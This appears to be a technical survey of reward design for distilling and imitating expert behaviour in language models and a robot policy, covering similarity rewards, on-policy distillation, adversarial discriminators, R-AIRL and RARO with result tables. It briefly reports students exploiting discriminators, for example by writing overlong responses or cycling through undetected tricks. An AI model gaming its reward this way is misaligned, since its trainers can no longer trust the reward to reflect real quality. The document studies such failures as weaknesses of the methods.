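Most of the language-model methods below that involve practice use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and scores each one. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, and the update makes responses with positive advantages more likely. GRPO trains no value function, so it has none that could become outdated when the discriminator changes. Adding a constant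 to every score in a group doesn't change the advantages.

### A correct paraphrase with a low score

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, apply a tracking reward to text. They split each expert solution into steps. The model receives the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons privately, and then writes the next step. Its reward is

r = 2M / T,

where T is the total number of elements in the model's step and the expert's step, and M is the number that match. To find M, the algorithm takes the longest run of elements that the two steps share, then repeats the search on either side of it. A response in the wrong format earns −1.

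Suppose the problem is 3x = 12 and the expert's step is "Divide both sides by 3 to get x = 4". If each word, number and symbol is one element, two possible steps score as follows:

| Model's step | Correct? | Matching elements | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| x must be 4 because 3 times 4 is 12 | Yes | 2 of 10 | 0.20 |
| Divide both sides by 3 to get x = 5 | No | 9 of 10 | 0.90 |

The wrong step gets more than four times the reward of the correct paraphrase. Comparing characters instead of words would change the rewards but not their order.

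Parts of the method reduce this problem. The reward doesn't depend on the model's private reasoning, so the model can reason differently from the expert. Deng and colleagues also got better results when they gave the model the title of the next step, which narrows down what the expert could have written.

Starting from the expert's earlier steps is similar to how DeepMimic starts episodes partway through a clip. But each rollout here lasts only one step, so the model never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes.

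Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 1,000 hard maths problems with solutions from the DeepSeek R1 model. They compared their reward with supervised fine-tuning and with a verified-answer reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A verified-answer reward teaches nothing when every attempt at a problem fails, as often happens on hard problems. These are average scores on four competition-level maths benchmarks:

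| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's reasoning | 16.6 |
| Verified-answer reward | 24.5 |
| Similarity reward on the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity reward on each step | 27.6 |
| Similarity reward on each step, then verified-answer reward | 28.3 |

The step-by-step reward's lead over the verified-answer reward is small and comes partly from very small benchmarks. On two of them, solving one more problem adds 3.3 points. When Deng and colleagues averaged 32 attempts per problem on three benchmarks, the step-by-step reward was ahead on only one. The method also depends on discarding prompts where all the model's attempts score about the same. Without this filter, the average score fell to 24.7%, no better than the untrained model.

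The same reward worked for programming, where each action is a command. The trained model fixed 8.6% of a standard set of real software issues, compared with 4.2% for another team's fine-tuned version of the same base model. Differences in the two teams' training data may explain part of the gain. Deng and colleagues say their approach needs demonstrations that divide cleanly into steps and a model that can already produce coherent attempts.

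### Matching a teacher's token probabilities

On-policy distillation avoids comparing texts. The student writes its own response, and the teacher reports how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. In the form that Zhu and Wang (2026) give in *TAD*, the learning signal for token a in state s is

log π_teacher(a|s) − log π_student(a|s).

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.39. If the student gives it 0.3 and the teacher 0.6, the signal is +0.69. The average signal over tokens sampled from the student in a given state is the negative of the reverse KL divergence.

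AIRL's logit reward estimates a similar log ratio but has to learn it from samples. On-policy distillation calculates the ratio directly because both models' probabilities are available. Like DAgger, it provides expert feedback on states the learner has reached. A paraphrase scores well if the teacher could plausibly have generated it.

The teacher must be available throughout training and provide its probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) points out that proprietary models often return only text. Even with an open teacher, the method is hard to apply if the two models divide text into tokens differently.

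### Discriminators that read whole responses

When only the teacher's text is available, a discriminator can supply the missing feedback. Ye and colleagues call their method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer, which gives a single score D to a whole response. For each prompt, training minimises

−log sigmoid( D(teacher's response) − D(student's response) ).

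The discriminator's loss is 0.13 if the teacher's response scores 2 points higher than the student's, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The student's reward is the score of its response, and the student and discriminator train in alternation, as in GAIL.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that the best possible score is

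log( teacher's probability of the response / student's probability of the response ) + c,

where c depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels in GRPO. The reward needs no measure of similarity between texts. It encourages any response that the teacher would give more often than the student does.

Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and about 200,000 prompts. GAD beat supervised fine-tuning for all five student models on all four test sets. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a score of 50 meant parity with its own. On the main test set, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. The fine-tuned student shared more word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did but scored lower, so overlap in wording was a poor measure of quality.

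The GAD student's responses on the main test set averaged 439 tokens, a third longer than the teacher's 329. The judge was instructed to consider the level of detail, so some of the gain may come from length. The researchers also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which saved version of each model to report. Human raters provide some independent support for the gain, as they preferred GAD's responses more than half the time in almost every comparison.

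GAD works best when the discriminator and student are evenly matched. With a 3-billion-parameter student, replacing the 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8. Freezing the discriminator was worse, because after about 300 steps the student had learned to exploit it by writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens.

Ma and colleagues changed the discriminator's training data so that half of each batch comes from a pool of recent comparisons. The discriminator therefore keeps training against mistakes the student has temporarily stopped making. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. Trained only on current responses, the best discriminator scores A 2.77 points above B. If half of each batch comes from a pool that contains A and B equally often, the gap shrinks to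 2.01, so one unusual batch has less influence.

If there were only two kinds of answer, this smaller gap would not affect the student, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. With more kinds of answer, the pool matters when it changes some gaps more than others.

The pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over GAD, depending on the student and the judge. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once, compared with six times in the matching GAD run. In that GAD run, the discriminator correctly identified the teacher's response in 89% of new pairs on average, so the student was still easy to tell from its teacher for most of training.

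*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that distillation does not need an adversary. The method collects one response per prompt from the student before training and pairs it with the teacher's response. After a short period of fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the student to make the teacher's response more likely relative to its own earlier one, with no discriminator and no further rollouts. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, trained ten times faster and used 27% less peak memory.

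Chen and colleagues expect these fixed examples to become less informative as the student moves away from its original behaviour. Their results suggest that for ordinary chat, much of the benefit comes from showing the student its own typical mistakes, and that the student doesn't need to see new ones throughout training.

### Labelling reasoning by its answer

A discriminator that only learns who wrote a text may pick up style instead of good reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore changes the labels. Its method, R-AIRL, sorts written reasoning into two groups:

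| Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|
| The expert's reasoning | The model's reasoning, if its answer differs from the expert's |
| The model's reasoning, if its answer agrees with the expert's | The expert's reasoning with errors added |

For maths problems, the added errors include changed numbers and flipped plus or minus signs. Both groups now contain text by both authors, so authorship alone no longer separates the groups.

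In one test on grade-school maths with a 3-billion-parameter model, labelling responses by who wrote them gave 31% accuracy, while labelling them by whether they agreed with the expert's answer gave 56%. Adding errors to the expert's reasoning barely changed that accuracy, but it made the reward better at picking the best of several responses.

The discriminator reads the prompt and the text so far and outputs a probability D that the reasoning is good. The reward for a token is the logit of D, as in AIRL. The researchers tried scoring every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one, with each unscored token taking the next available score. R-AIRL then averages the rewards over the response and gives every token the same advantage, so even the version that scores every token does not reward good steps separately from bad ones.

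R-AIRL uses replay buffers and three discriminator updates per policy update. It also clips extreme token rewards to stabilise training, though clipping seems to matter little. In a test of six clipping settings, accuracy ranged from 52% to 58%, and the setting without clipping tied for the best result.

The table shows accuracy when the discriminator scores only the last token, which was usually the best version:

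| Task | Model | Fine-tuning (%) | R-AIRL (%) | Verified-answer reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Grade-school maths | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| Grade-school maths | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Mixed academic questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| Mixed academic questions | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| Mixed academic questions | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
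| Medical questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Medical questions | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| Medical questions | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, but only the maths gains are clearly larger than the margins of error, about two points either way. The verified-answer reward did best in all nine. Scoring every token could be much less stable, and on grade-school maths it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 85.8% to 38.4%.

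Although the paper describes R-AIRL as working without a verifier, checking the model's answer against a correct expert answer is nearly the same as verifying it. R-AIRL's results therefore don't show how well a discriminator would do on tasks such as essay writing, where good responses don't share a final answer.

The labels also make the trained discriminator more useful than GAIL's, which in theory ends up giving the expert and learner the same scores. R-AIRL's discriminator learns to separate good reasoning from bad, so it can still tell them apart when the model imitates well. Choosing the response it scored highest out of 16 improved accuracy in 26 of 27 cases, by up to 17.4 points.

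### A direct comparison on the same models

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, compare a discriminator reward with a form of matching reward on the same models and data. The matching reward lets the model reason freely and then measures how likely it is to give the expert's answer:

r = log π(expert's answer | question, model's reasoning).

The researchers also tried a version based on the average probability per token and reported whichever did better.

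Their discriminator method, RARO, uses a critic that reasons in writing before it decides. The critic sees the expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, without the reasoning behind either. It then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. On the maths tasks, the rewards are:

| Critic's decision | Critic's reward | Model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
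| Picks the model's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The tie option helps when the two answers are equally good. A critic that can only guess gets an average reward of 0.5 by picking one, so it does better by declaring a tie. The model then gets a steady reward of 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. The critic learned to declare a tie about 70% of the time. Removing the option lowered accuracy on a set of general maths problems from 41.3% to 38.6%.

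The same language model generates the answers and acts as the critic, and half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of past answers. Without this store, the model cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, and training eventually collapsed.

The comparison covered Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, as well as general maths and poetry. A poem's score is how often GPT-5 preferred it to the human expert's poem:

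| Task and model size | Untrained (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Matching reward (%) | RARO (%) | Verified-answer reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Maths, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| Maths, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| Maths, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 25.0 | – |

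RARO beat the matching reward every time. Cai and colleagues suspect that the matching reward failed on Countdown because the untrained model's probabilities carried too little information. The reward also favours only the expert's way of writing an answer, even when another is equally correct. For example, with the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, both 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) and 48/(19 − 11 − 6) equal 24. This preference cannot fully explain the failure, because fine-tuning on the same answers reached 40.7%.

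The experiment tested one kind of matching reward. It did not include step-by-step similarity or on-policy distillation, so it does not show that discriminators beat matching in general.

A result from Cai and colleagues weakens the case for replacing the adversary with DPO on every task. They ran up to three rounds of DPO, with the expert's answers preferred to the model's own. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored at most 36.9% on maths, below the 44.2% it scored before training. *SODA* built its preference pairs from the untrained student's responses and tested chat, so the two results do not contradict each other.

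RARO needed more training steps than the verified-answer reward on Countdown, and each step took 15% to 32% longer on the two maths tasks. Training on poetry was also less stable, and rewards repeatedly rose and fell. Cai and colleagues warn that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that its written explanations don't reveal a clear, stable standard.

### Distilling a robot policy from joint positions

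The question of what the teacher reveals also arises for robot foundation models. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Trajectory-only adversarial distillation (TAD) trains such a model when the teacher provides recorded trajectories but no probabilities.

Zhu and Wang recorded 12,800 samples of a teacher's eight joint positions as it put objects on a plate in simulation. They trained a discriminator to tell these samples from the joint positions of the student, a 7-billion-parameter model called OpenVLA-OFT, and used the discriminator's logit as the student's reward. The student received no reward for completing the task during this training.

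They compared TAD with on-policy distillation from the same teacher, testing each policy on 256 episodes:

| Policy | Practice rollouts | Succeeded at some point (%) | Successful at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before practice | 0 | 26.2 | 20.3 |
| TAD, halfway | 38,400 | 68.8 | 46.5 |
| TAD, best result | 76,800 | 76.6 | 58.6 |
| On-policy distillation, early | 5,120 | 73.8 | 53.1 |
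| On-policy distillation, best result | 15,360 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| Teacher | – | 93.8 | 77.3 |

The final difference between the methods is small enough to be chance, but TAD's best run used five times as many rollouts as on-policy distillation and made 12.5 times as many training passes over complete batches. On-policy distillation gives feedback on each part of an action, whereas TAD combines its rewards into one advantage for the whole rollout. This may explain why TAD used more rollouts and passes, but the two methods also update the policy differently.

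TAD's reward measures how closely the student matches the teacher, not whether it completes the task. The joint positions don't show where the object is, so an arm could move like the teacher and still miss the object. In one test episode, the student put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away.

In an early version, the discriminator also took actions as input and reached 99.8% accuracy, but the student did not improve. A later version kept the discriminator design fixed and succeeded in 26.2% of episodes with a low policy learning rate and 68.8% with one 25 times higher. The runs also differed in length, so they don't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but they suggest that the reward was not the only obstacle.

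Zhu and Wang showed that a discriminator can improve a large robot policy without access to the teacher's probabilities. They did not test fine-tuning the policy on the same teacher trajectories with behaviour cloning, so their results do not show whether the discriminator works better.
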